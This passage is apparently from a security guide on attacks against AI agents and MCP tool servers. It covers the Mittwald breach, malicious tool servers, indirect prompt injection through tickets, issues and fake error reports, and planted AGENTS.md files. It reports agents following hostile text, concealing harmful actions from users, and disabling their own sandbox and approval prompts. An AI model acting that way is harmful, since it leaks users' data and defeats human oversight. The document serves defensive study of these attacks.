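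The attacker had read the session tokens of customers who used the MCP server. Like the tokens stolen from Drift, these worked without a password or a second factor. Each gave access to mStudio with the customer's rights, including every project that customer could reach. Mittwald counted 56 compromised projects. The company said that the attacker had read no passwords and that it had found no customer data published online. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt* reports traces of access to files, databases or mailboxes in some of the projects.

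On 5 November, Mittwald blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker, paused new sign-ups and disabled logins to mStudio. It also disabled SSH, which customers use to control their projects remotely, and revoked all the tokens and blocked API keys as a precaution. But an intruder with a customer's full rights can create new keys and accounts that still work after the stolen token is revoked. Mittwald therefore told customers who had used the MCP server to look for SSH users they had not created and replace any passwords for databases, mail and outside services stored in their projects.

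Customers regained access on 7 November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, reports that the attackers attacked again during the night before 12 November, this time through a flaw in the company's public website. Mittwald took the site offline and shut off mStudio and SSH a second time, then restored them on 13 November. It said it had not found that the attackers accessed its internal systems in this second attack. Customers' websites and mailboxes kept running. The MCP server stayed off, and Mittwald referred customers to its command-line tool.

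Mittwald has not explained the flaw. It could have been in the company's own code or in an open-source MCP library, according to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026). Robert Meyer, the managing director, promised a detailed account for the week of 9 November. The company had not published it by 13 November and appears not to have done so by early December.

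Meyer also said that the attacker appeared to have used AI tools. By his account, the logs show only seconds between some steps that would take a person much longer. An ordinary script can work just as fast. Martin asked Mittwald how it had distinguished AI tools from a script and got no immediate answer, so AI involvement remains the company's interpretation.

The attacker tested the MCP server, tried simple injections elsewhere for several days and then returned to the MCP server. This order suggests that the attacker compared controls, as in Böhme and Moore's model, and found the MCP server to be the easiest route. But Meyer says that the attacker used diversionary tactics, and the injections may have been among them.

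The design of the connection affected the damage as much as the flaw did. A customer who wanted an assistant to restart one website gave the tool server a token that gave access to everything. Cornelißen advises users of such connections to check whether the token can be limited to single projects or to read-only access. Mittwald's server, like Drift, also held working tokens for many customers in one place, so one flaw exposed them all.

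### Five advisories for the TypeScript kit

On 20 October, the day before the first test at Mittwald, the MCP project published five security advisories for its official TypeScript kit, a library of ready-made code for building clients and servers in that programming language. Despite the timing, nobody has shown that Mittwald's server had any of the flaws they describe. The flaws did not affect tool servers that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the client directly rather than over the web.

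Cornelißen (2026), in *MCP-SDK*, explains that for three of the five, installing the update is not enough.

| Flaw | Severity | Result of updating alone | What else the developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client receives another's replies | High | The affected server stops working | Restructure the code |
| The server accepts tokens meant for other services | Medium | The flaw stays open | Turn on a check, in two places |
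| A single request exhausts the server's memory | High | The flaw stays open | Set a limit on input |
| A client forwards keys to another website | Medium | Fixed | Replace keys that may have leaked |
| Experimental background tasks are not tied to a session | High | Fixed | Nothing |

The misdirected replies come from the way the protocol numbers its messages. Every client starts at zero, so two clients will normally send requests with the same numbers. This does no harm if the server keeps a separate connection object for each client or request. If a developer created one object at start-up and shared it, the kit could deliver one client's answer to another. An employee using the support agent to look up one customer might then receive the record a colleague had requested.

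Developers had good reason to write the code that way, because the examples in four of the project's official companion packages did the same. The project has corrected the examples, but it cannot fix the servers people built from them. The updated kit does not allow the object to be shared, so an affected server fails after the update until someone rewrites that part. The failure is inconvenient, but it alerts the developer to the problem.

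The flaw in token checking gives no such signal. The update adds the missing audience check but leaves it off. To use it, the developer has to tell the kit which audience to expect and write code that reports the audience of each incoming token. If only the first change is made, the server rejects every request, and a hurried developer might turn the check off again.

The specification already required this check, but many versions of the official kit did not perform it. A developer who trusted the kit to follow the specification would have had no reason to add it. The project can't easily supply a default because only the company knows what its login system writes into its tokens.

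The memory flaw has a similar cause. The kit did not limit how many items it would examine in one request, so an attacker could crash the server without logging in, using a request within the standard size limit. The new setting for this limit is also off until the developer chooses a number, because the right number depends on the largest input that the server's tools must accept.

Companies that track security by version number can miss these two flaws. The support company's tool server runs the newest version of the kit, so a scanner that compares versions would wrongly report both as fixed. To detect them, someone has to read the server's settings or send it a token issued for a different service.

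### Surveys of published and exposed servers

Akamai used an automated, AI-supported tool to examine how about 300 official MCP servers check who is calling, what their tools can do and how they send commands to the systems behind them. Its report describes flaws in three servers, each of which gives agents access to databases.

The server for Apache Doris, a data-analysis system, had the most elaborate defences of the three. A dedicated component verified each user, assigned a clearance level and validated queries. But the server did not check the database name, one of five values a client could send with a query. It placed that name at the start of the finished query, and the validator examined only the first part of the query. Anyone with access to a connected client could therefore run any command on the database.

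The server for Apache Pinot, another analysis system, required no login when its owner enabled web access. It checked only that a query began with the command for reading data, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10. StarTree, which develops the server, added a login option two weeks after Akamai's report, but the weak query check is still in the code. The third server, for Alibaba's database service, showed the structure of tables to users who had not logged in, and Alibaba decided not to fix the flaw.

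Akamai presents the three as samples of a broader problem. Readers can't work out a failure rate from three out of 300 (1%), because Akamai doesn't say how many of the others it found sound or how many flaws its tool could have missed. The variety of designs is better evidence of a broader problem. Akamai had expected a common baseline of security but found that each developer had made different choices about logins, stored credentials and access to the system behind the server.

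Trend Micro searched the internet for servers that anyone could contact. Its first scan found 492 servers with neither client authentication nor encryption (*Über das Netzwerk exponierte MCP-Server sind Backdoors*). A scan some months later found 1,467 exposed servers, of which 1,227 used an outdated method of communication (*Cloud ist das neue Schlachtfeld für MCP-Sicherheit*). Seventy hosts offered a tool for running database commands, and 39 offered a program that stores agents' memories.

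The number of exposed servers almost tripled, giving attackers who scan the internet more targets. Use of MCP was also growing fast, so without a count of all servers we can't tell whether their owners became more careless. Some of the 1,467 exposed servers may be abandoned experiments or decoys. At least three offered a tool for patients' progress notes, but we can't tell from the tool's name whether it gave access to real records.

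Trend Micro also analysed the source code of more than 19,000 MCP servers and, in 48% of them, found a recommendation to store secrets unencrypted in configuration files. A developer who follows this advice can end up with files that leak credentials when an agent reads them or someone publishes them by mistake.

### Servers built to steal

Unlike a flawed server, which a company can patch, a malicious server works as its developer intended. The package postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service, and had about 1,500 downloads a week. In version 1.0.16, its developer inserted one line of code that added a hidden recipient to every message. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* reports that the copied emails included password resets, invoices and internal memos.

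The security company Koi discovered the change when its software flagged the new version's behaviour. Techzine says the forwarding lasted for months, but BeyondMachines' *First malicious MCP Server discovered, stealing data from AI-Powered email systems* dates its start to September 2025, the month Koi reported it, which would mean it lasted weeks at most.

The security company Straiker reported in February 2026 that criminals had copied a genuine open-source tool server for Oura, a maker of health-tracking rings. They had created fake GitHub accounts to make the copy look well supported and listed it in a public directory of MCP servers. Anyone who ran the copy installed an infostealer, the type of program that stole the passwords used in the Snowflake breaches.

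Nobody has tested the usual checks against both servers, but the way each attack worked makes the likely results fairly clear.

| Check | postmark-mcp | Oura copy |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the tool descriptions | Misses it | Misses it |
| Approving each call | Misses it, because the server adds the recipient afterwards | Misses it, because the malware needs no tool call |
| Looking at popularity and contributors | Misses it | Misses it, because the criminals faked them |
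| Comparing each new version with the last | Catches it | Misses it if the first version is already malicious |
| Tracing the package to the original project | Catches it | Catches it |
| Restricting files and network destinations | Misses it, because the copies leave through the mail service | Limits what it can steal |

Approval fails in the first case even when the employee reads every word. The harness shows the employee a message and one recipient, the employee approves both, and the tool server then sends something else. The company could detect this only by comparing the approved message with the mail provider's record of what it delivered.

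*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied how cheaply an attacker could produce such servers and how well scanners detect them. It defined 13 harmful behaviours, including sending files to an attacker, deleting an agent's memory and using the computer's processors without permission. Its system prompts a coding model to write a tool with one of these behaviours. A second program checks that the tool works and differs enough from earlier ones, and sends failures back for another attempt. Without this variety, a scanner that recognised one tool would recognise all its copies.

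A working malicious tool cost an average of 1.3 to 3.3 US cents to make with the four commercial models for which Hu and colleagues give prices, even though the models' makers train them to refuse harmful requests. The researchers made 1,300 purely malicious tools, 100 for each behaviour. They also collected 10,573 real tools from three public directories, hid malicious code in 5,727 of them and kept the other 4,846 unchanged for comparison.

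They then tried six scanners on the collection: VirusTotal (a commercial service that checks files for malware), two general programs for analysing code, and three scanners for agent tools from Tencent, Cisco and Ant Group. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

False alarms matter more in a real directory than in this test, where most of the tools were malicious. Suppose one tool in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches 90% of malicious tools but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a directory of 10,000 tools, it would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 500. Fewer than 2% of its warnings would be right, and reviewers would probably soon stop reading them closely.

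The experiment doesn't show how common malicious tools are, because the researchers made all of them and did not release them to users. Even a better code scanner can't check a tool that runs on its supplier's computers, because the customer never sees the code. The customer can only watch how the tool behaves, and the supplier can change it at any time.

A company can reduce the damage from a malicious tool without recognising it. Hu and colleagues point out that a tool usually can't see the user's request unless the agent passes it on, but a tool on the user's computer inherits the agent's access to files, including stored credentials and memory. Running each tool server in its own sandbox would remove most of that access. The official guidance recommends sandboxing local servers but doesn't require it. It requires a client with one-click installation to show the user the exact command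 it will run, but the command to start a malicious server can look the same as the command for a genuine one.

A malicious server can attack before the agent uses any tool. During the login exchange, it is supposed to give the client the address of the authorisation server. It can instead give an internal address, such as the address of the cloud metadata service that supplied the credentials in the Capital One breach. If the client runs in a company's cloud, it may send the request from inside the network. The guidance recommends that clients block private addresses but does not require it. A malicious server can also put code in login links, so the guidance requires clients to accept only web addresses and not to open them through the system's command interpreter.

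### Ordinary web flaws and what agents add

David writes that the lesson of the Mittwald breach "is older than AI" and recommends treating a tool server like any other API, with narrowly scoped tokens, logs and a security review before launch. Most of the evidence supports this. Web developers have dealt with SQL injection, missing logins and unchecked tokens for many years, and each of the five advisories describes a kind of mistake that a conventional web service could contain. A line of code that secretly copies e-mail would be just as harmful in a mail program without AI.

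The support company probably already employs people who can find such flaws, but they can review only the tool servers they know about, which may not include the one the pilot team connected.

Ordinary remedies don't cover everything, and Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) separates old threats that AI amplifies from new ones. One difference is that a company can usually assume a logged-in employee decided what to send to a conventional program, whereas in an agent system a model may generate the values after reading a stranger's ticket. Exploiting the Doris flaw, for example, required access to a connected client, but an outsider could gain some of that access through a ticket that steers the agent, even if every login check worked correctly.

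Malicious tools also differ from conventional malware in how they get to run. Conventional malware usually exploits a flaw or persuades a person to open it. An installed tool runs whenever the model selects it for a task based on its description, so an attacker can try to get a malicious tool selected by writing a more appealing description. The protocol doesn't require tool names to be unique across servers. If two servers both offer a tool called "search", the client should add something to tell them apart, but a client that doesn't may send a customer's details to the wrong one.

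A developer can repair the Doris server by checking the database name in code, then test the repair. No comparable repair exists for a tool description, because the model has to read it to know what the tool does. An administrator can approve each description and have the harness block the tool if the text changes. This stops later tampering, but the administrator still has to recognise a harmful description when first approving it.

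## Text the agent reads as a way to give it orders

An administrator can review a tool's description once and have the harness block later changes. That doesn't work for tickets, because every ticket is new and usually comes from a stranger. An attacker can put instructions in a ticket and wait for the agent to read it, without a stolen token or a malicious tool server. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker never addresses the agent, which finds the instructions while working for somebody else.

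### How a hostile ticket causes harm

Suppose a stranger fills in the support company's public contact form, which requires no login. Most of the ticket is an ordinary complaint about a late refund. In the last paragraph, the stranger imitates a note from the company's staff and says the reply should include another customer's order history. The ticket has no effect while it waits in the queue.

When an employee asks the agent to answer the ticket, the harness adds its text to the model's input. The model may ignore the false note, warn the employee about it or follow it. If the model follows the note, it proposes looking up the second customer in the database and then e-mailing the stranger.

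The text can do harm because the agent may look up any customer and e-mail anything to anyone. The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to limit its authority, here by allowing lookups only of the customer who wrote the ticket. That would protect other customers' records even if the text still misled the model.

Users may never notice a successful attack, because they tend to see only the agent's final response, which can look normal (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In one of the paper's scenarios, a marketing e-mail contains instructions for an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. If the agent also saves hostile text to its memory, the text can influence it again in later sessions.

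The security company Reco tested an attack similar to the hostile ticket on a sales agent for Salesforce that ran on Anthropic's Fable model. It planted a fake internal routing note in a customer record. The model followed the note and looked up a different company's deals, although its standing instructions were to treat such records as passive data and report any orders in them. One success doesn't show how often the model would fail, and an attacker would still have needed a way to get the answer out, since the lookup alone sent nothing to an outsider.

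### Why filters leak

A filter that scans incoming text and blocks apparent injections can't determine from the words alone whether the writer is entitled to make a request. "Please send the invoice to my new address" is routine if the account's owner sends it and an attempted theft if anyone else does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore calls injection "an authorization problem, not a content problem".

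Attackers can also reword a message until it gets through. Early tests didn't measure this because they used fixed attacks. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, came with a set of hand-written injections, and a defence could score well by stopping those. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites the injections to get past each defence. In tests with GPT-4o mini, a small model, a purpose-built filter called PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

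An earlier study, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), also used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original papers, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Filters still make attackers work harder. Google says its combination of trained models, filters and other safeguards makes attacks more difficult, expensive and complex. In Böhme and Moore's terms, this makes one route more expensive to attack without closing it. Adding more layers may help less than a company expects, because Ling and colleagues found that current defences are "weakly compositional", meaning they don't combine reliably into a stronger whole.

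### A public issue and a false error report

In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official MCP server. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public GitHub repository. According to *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025), a malicious issue led an AI assistant to read the user's private repositories and copy their contents, including salary information, into a public pull request (a proposed code change).

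The assistant held one personal access token that covered both public and private repositories. With a token for the public repository alone, it would have had no private data to copy. The attack also needed no e-mail or upload tool, because the assistant put the data in the pull request. A company listing the ways an agent can leak data therefore has to include every place where the agent can write and outsiders can read.

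Coding agents can do more damage, because they run commands. The service Sentry collects error reports from software. Websites that use it publish a key in their code that only lets visitors' browsers report errors. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report. In Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), researchers did this and included a false "Resolution" that looked like Sentry's own advice. When a developer asked a coding agent to fix open errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the attacker's code with the developer's permissions. Tenet calls the attack "agentjacking".

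Tenet reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. According to Muncaster (2026), in *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, more than 100 agents acted on Tenet's false reports, even when prompted to ignore untrusted data.

Tenet Security also found 2,388 organisations with a key that would accept false reports. This is an upper limit on how many of them were exposed, because Tenet's count doesn't show how many let a coding agent read the reports and run commands. The same caution applies to Tenet's follow-up estimate in August that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable to a related trick with fake reports, which Coker (2026) describes in *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*.

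According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. An attacker can presumably get around the filter by using a different string. But Sentry's position has some merit, because the key has to be public for the service to work, and Sentry can't easily tell a real crash on a stranger's computer from an invented one.

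Tenet, which specialises in securing agents, concludes that only a check at the moment the agent acts can catch the attack. Such a check would help, but so would running the agent in a sandbox without cloud keys, because there would then be little for the attacker's code to steal.

### Success rates and the number of attempts

Published attack success rates range from zero to over 90%, partly because testers count different things and allow different numbers of attempts. Dziemian and colleagues describe one edition of a recurring public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Each entrant controlled one piece of outside text, such as an e-mail or a code comment. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and hid it from the user.

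Developers report their own tests in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and Digital Applied (2026) gives one from the June card for Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026) describes a smaller public test of Opus 4.6, in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to e-mail an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret.

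The hardest recent test, from Google DeepMind, used AI agents as the attackers (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*).

| Model | Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public competition | About 19,600 in total | 8.5% of attempts succeeded, in all 37 scored scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Public competition | About 12,000 in total | 0.5% of attempts succeeded, in 13 of 37 scenarios |
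| Claude Opus 4.6 | System card, coding | 200 | None succeeded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | System card, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% success |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | System card, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% success, or 57.1% with extra safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | E-mail challenge | 6,000 in total | None succeeded |
| Claude Fable 5 | System card, coding | 200 per scenario | 0.41% success |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacking agents | 150 per scenario | 66% of scenarios broken |
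| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacking agents | 320 per scenario | 90% of scenarios broken |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Attacking agents | 150 per scenario | 13% of scenarios broken |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Attacking agents | 320 per scenario | 34% of scenarios broken |

A low success rate per attempt can become a high chance of success over many attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, though. Opus 4.6's 17.8% rate on a graphical interface would imply 86% after ten independent attempts, but the measured rate was below 79% after 200. Some scenarios are probably easy to break and others close to immune. An average across all of them is a poor guide to the risk for one company's ticket queue.

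How robust Fable 5 is depends on what the 0.41% measures. If it is the share of attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts on one scenario would have a 56% chance of at least one success. If it is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, the model is far more robust. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09%, so Fable 5 did better on either reading.

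The competition's percentages also leave out some harm, because an attack usually didn't count if the agent disclosed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment test in roughly half of those. A leaked record still harms a company if the agent mentions it afterwards. However, entrants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

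Later results look better. Kurakin and colleagues report that fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, calls that model the company's most robust so far on the external benchmark. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on injection, and the GPT models had some of the lower attack success rates in the competition. But attacks saved from an earlier contest can't adapt to a new model, so these scores share some of the weakness of AgentDojo's.

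### What the attacking agents found

Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which an agent does one job, such as booking a tutoring session, and the last tool result contains hostile text. The text asks for an unrelated action, such as recording someone's blood pressure. They deliberately chose harmless actions, since a model may refuse a request it recognises as dangerous, such as leaking a password, yet still follow a stranger's instructions when they look innocent.

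That distinction makes the e-mail challenge less reassuring. Irarrázaval's assistant had explicit rules against revealing secrets, and a request to reveal one is obviously harmful. A hostile ticket that asks the support agent to change a delivery address looks much more like ordinary work.

For each scenario, the researchers ran 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent could test 20 pieces of text, and after each test it received a score showing how close the target model had come to the desired action. The agents shared notes and could see the best attempts so far.

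The attacker's strength made a large difference. Three weaker Gemini models failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario within 150 attempts, while Argon broke itself in 13. Argon was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task, and at rewording text that might arouse suspicion. Agentjacking relied on a similar disguise, since a developer who asks for a fix expects the agent to follow a resolution. This may help explain why Tenet reports 85% for coding agents while the February system card reports zero for coding, though the two tests also differed in other ways.

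Attackers also improved with practice. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's attacks in 35% of scenarios when Argon had no stored strategies, but in only 5% when Argon could record what had worked and reuse it in later scenarios.

These numbers probably overstate the danger to a deployed product. Google DeepMind switched off the defences that normally surround its models, and a stranger who sends tickets doesn't receive a score after each one. In a separate test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with those defences on, attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in six scenarios within 25 attempts each. With the defences off, they had broken the same model in 99 of the 100 new scenarios. But the AgentDojo test used a weaker attacker and fewer attempts, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the outer defences.

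### Will better models solve the problem?

The case for optimism is stronger than it was in 2025. The Decoder reported that in an earlier Gray Swan competition, attackers beat all 22 models at least once in every category of test, and nearly every attack worked after ten tries. By contrast, Irarrázaval's 6,000 e-mails all failed. If they were independent and equally good attempts, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.05%. Willison was surprised by the result and thinks developers' training against injection is making attacks much harder.

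Developers' own assurances deserve more caution. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (May 2025) described Gemini 2.5 as the company's most secure model family to date. Gemini 2.5 Pro then had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in Gray Swan's competition. These findings are compatible, since a model can be more secure than its predecessors but less secure than its competitors. Of the competition's saved attacks, 16% succeeded against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

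This robustness seems to depend more on which company trained the model, and how, than on the model's general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to injection, and with so few models it could easily have been chance. A support company that picks a capable but cheaper model may therefore get very little protection. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted injection in just 1% of Google DeepMind's scenarios.

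Attackers get better models too. Argon was both the most robust target in the study and the most dangerous attacker. Anyone can also rent the model a company uses, build a rough copy of its support agent, and refine a ticket in private before sending it once. The company would then see one odd ticket instead of 300. Attacks appear to transfer fairly well. Those that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model in the competition.

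Making a model better at resisting injected text also can't stop attacks that don't use any. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reviews four attacks that researchers published within about ten days in July, including one by Manifold Security that used no injected text. The Claude for Chrome extension has built-in tasks that start with a click, and another browser extension could forge that click and make Claude read the user's Gmail. The fix is to check that the click is real.

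In September, Check Point showed that a specially worded prompt could open a hidden channel between two ChatGPT accounts. Ladner (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-Sicherheitslücke* that the channel ran through an internal service that both accounts' isolated environments could reach, and that OpenAI took the service offline. The attacker could read whatever the victim's session could reach, including the history and files of the affected chat and anything available through connected applications such as Gmail or GitHub.

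Better models will probably make injection rare for companies that use them, which is worth paying for, but they don't provide the kind of guarantee that SQL's separate channels do. Willison still advises against deploying a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage. That seems right while a determined attacker still succeeds in one in three scenarios in the best published result. The next useful evidence may come from a three-week bug bounty on complete commercial agents, including their harnesses, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calls the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind.

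### Separating the plan from the data

Some designers accept that hostile text will sometimes mislead a model, so they limit the consequences. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It uses two models with an ordinary program between them.

In the support agent, the first model would receive the employee's request but not the ticket. It would write a short plan as code: fetch the ticket, extract the order number, look up the order, draft a reply and send it to the customer on record. The second model would read the ticket and fill in the order number, but would have no tools. The program would run the plan, track where each value came from, and check a rule before every action. One rule might allow data from a customer's record to go only to that customer's address.

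A hostile ticket can't add a step to this plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads the ticket. But the ticket can still supply a false value. If the stranger gives another customer's order number, the program will look up the wrong order, and the rule about addresses has to stop the reply from reaching the stranger. How well CaMeL protects a company therefore depends on how well its rules are written. The ticket can also distort the wording of the reply.

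In tests by its designers, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. That loss is modest, but the tasks are short and well defined. The loss would probably be larger when the agent has to read something before it can know what to do. For example, an agent told to "sort out this customer's problem" would find it hard to make a plan without reading about the problem.

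There is still little evidence that such designs withstand a determined attacker. *AutoDojo* tested ten defences of several kinds and found that some, especially those that apply security rules to the whole system, still gave protection when the attacks adapted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, published the same month, objects that researchers had tested defences of this kind only against attacks chosen in advance. AutoDojo's rewriting is a start, but it makes few attempts and is a much weaker attack than 16 cooperating agents.

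### Keeping three abilities apart

A simpler approach is to limit which abilities one agent has at the same time. An agent with Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out can leak private data to a stranger, but removing any one of the three prevents this. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, builds on this by limiting an agent to at most two of three properties per session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

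The third property in Meta's Rule of Two is broader than the third in Willison's trifecta. A hostile ticket that tricks the support agent into issuing a refund leaks no data, so only the Rule of Two covers it.

Many products have all three abilities by design. Adversa AI's *Gemini Agent Security Risks* finds that Google's Gemini Agent has them by default, since it reads web pages, uses data from connected applications and can send information out through a browser. It cites a demonstration in which the title of a calendar invitation took control of which tools the agent used.

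Unlike CaMeL, neither rule has a measured loss in usefulness, because the loss depends on the agent's job. For the support agent, each choice removes something the company wanted.

| What the company takes away | What a hostile ticket can no longer do | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the customer database | Expose another customer's record | Answers about particular orders and refunds |
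| Direct reading of tickets | Reach the model in the attacker's own words | The time an employee spends reading and summarising each ticket |
| Permission to send mail or change records | Send data or issue a refund unaided | Replies outside working hours |

The company can also narrow an ability without removing it. An agent that can open only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket still has access to private data, but it can't leak other customers' data. This restriction has little effect on routine questions, but it prevents the agent from handling the occasional ticket that involves two accounts.

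The option in the third row is probably the easiest to adopt, because the agent can still draft every reply for an employee to send. Its protection depends on the employee comparing each draft with the ticket. An employee who sends 200 drafts a day without reading them has in effect restored the agent's permission to send mail.

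## Instruction files, settings, skills and memory

A hostile ticket normally affects only the session in which the agent reads it, but an attacker who changes something the agent loads at the start of every session can affect later sessions without attacking again. Most of the evidence on such attacks comes from coding agents, which keep their instructions and settings in ordinary files on a developer's computer. The support company is also exposed if its developers use coding agents to maintain its tool servers.

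### What loads before the work starts

A project instruction file is plain text that explains how to work in a folder, such as which tools to use and how to run the tests. OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and several other coding agents read a file called AGENTS.md. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and since September 2026 it has used AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code also checks every folder above the one it starts in, so one file can affect many projects.

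Settings determine which tool servers the harness starts, which commands need approval and where the harness sends requests to the model. The harness applies them in code, without the model checking whether they make sense. Skills add instructions and programs for particular tasks, and memory holds notes the agent saved in earlier sessions, such as the support agent's notes on past customers.

| What the agent loads | Who can change it | Who reviews a change | How long it lasts |
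|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | Anyone or any program that can write to the folder | Colleagues, if the project reviews such files as code | Until someone edits or deletes it |
| Settings | The user, contributors to the project and often the agent | Often only the user, in an approval prompt | Every later session, sometimes in every folder |
| Skill | Its author, or whoever takes over the author's account | An automated scanner, on some marketplaces | Until someone updates or removes it |
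| Memory | The agent, drawing on anything it reads | Usually nobody | Until someone deletes it or it expires |

Instruction files, settings, skills and memory all belong to the control plane, but people often handle them as documents. The security company Prompt Security calls AGENTS.md a "repo-level control plane for agent behavior", and *Indirect AGENTS.md Injection* (2026) finds that most teams have not dealt with the risk of tampering. An instruction file is a weak safeguard because the company needs the model to obey it every time, and the model may not. It can still be a strong means of attack, since an attacker may need the model to obey only once.

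An attacker can use compromised software to write the instruction file. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a compromised code library that checks whether it is running inside Codex. If so, it writes an AGENTS.md file telling the agent to add a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leave the change out of its summary. A colleague who reviewed only the summary would miss the delay. Codex also accepts an override file that replaces a project's usual instructions. A stranger can include one in a proposed code change to influence an agent that reviews the proposal.

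Settings can cause harm without involving the model. In 2025, Check Point Research showed that Codex started any tool servers listed in a project's settings without asking the user, and did not check again when those entries changed. Google Cloud describes a real malicious settings file, in a folder called "coding-challenge", that could download and run an attacker's code when a developer opened the project. Security scanners failed to detect it for several days. Forkast reports that the Miasma worm, which used to run when a developer installed a package, now runs when a developer opens a folder.

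### A planted file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an attack in which a coding agent on a customer's computer tried to install a software package already known to be malicious. The instruction came from an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where someone had started the agent. Most of the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, and the harmful step appeared near the end as routine setup. Forever Security blocked the installation before any code ran, but could not find out how the file had arrived.

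A website could have put the file in Downloads. Forever Security built a page that saves a file with a chosen name and contents to that folder without a click. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) notes that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default but show a notification, while Brave asked for approval. Nobody knows whether the attacker used this method.

Forever Security then ran the original file in an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions in more than 90% of attempts. It added the attacker's entry to the list of tool servers in its own settings and started a second copy of itself with the sandbox and approval prompts turned off. These settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would load the entry, whichever folder the user opened and even if the user had deleted the planted file.

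The 90% is better read as how often Codex followed the planted instructions than as how often malware took over a computer. David reports that most tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that Forever Security ran the real package only once. He also says the campaign behind the package delivers malware to Windows computers, whereas the planted file used a macOS program to start the installation. It is therefore unclear how much damage the package would have done on this customer's machine.

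Forever Security wrote an instruction file for Claude Code that presented the researchers' server as an internal company gateway. In about half of the tests, Claude changed the project's settings to send its requests there, and each request carried the user's account token. The researchers used a captured token on Anthropic's real service, which accepted them as the user. Their server could also reply in place of the model and propose commands, and in about a fifth of tests this led to code running in the same session. Claude seems harder to fool than Codex, but the two tests used different files with different aims, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

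Forever Security wrote, "There is nothing here for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch," because both agents worked as designed. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, neither company commented on the research, and both advise users to start agents in the project's own folder. Forever Security's statement is fair about the agents reading the file, but both attacks also depended on the agent rewriting its own settings, which a vendor can restrict in the harness.

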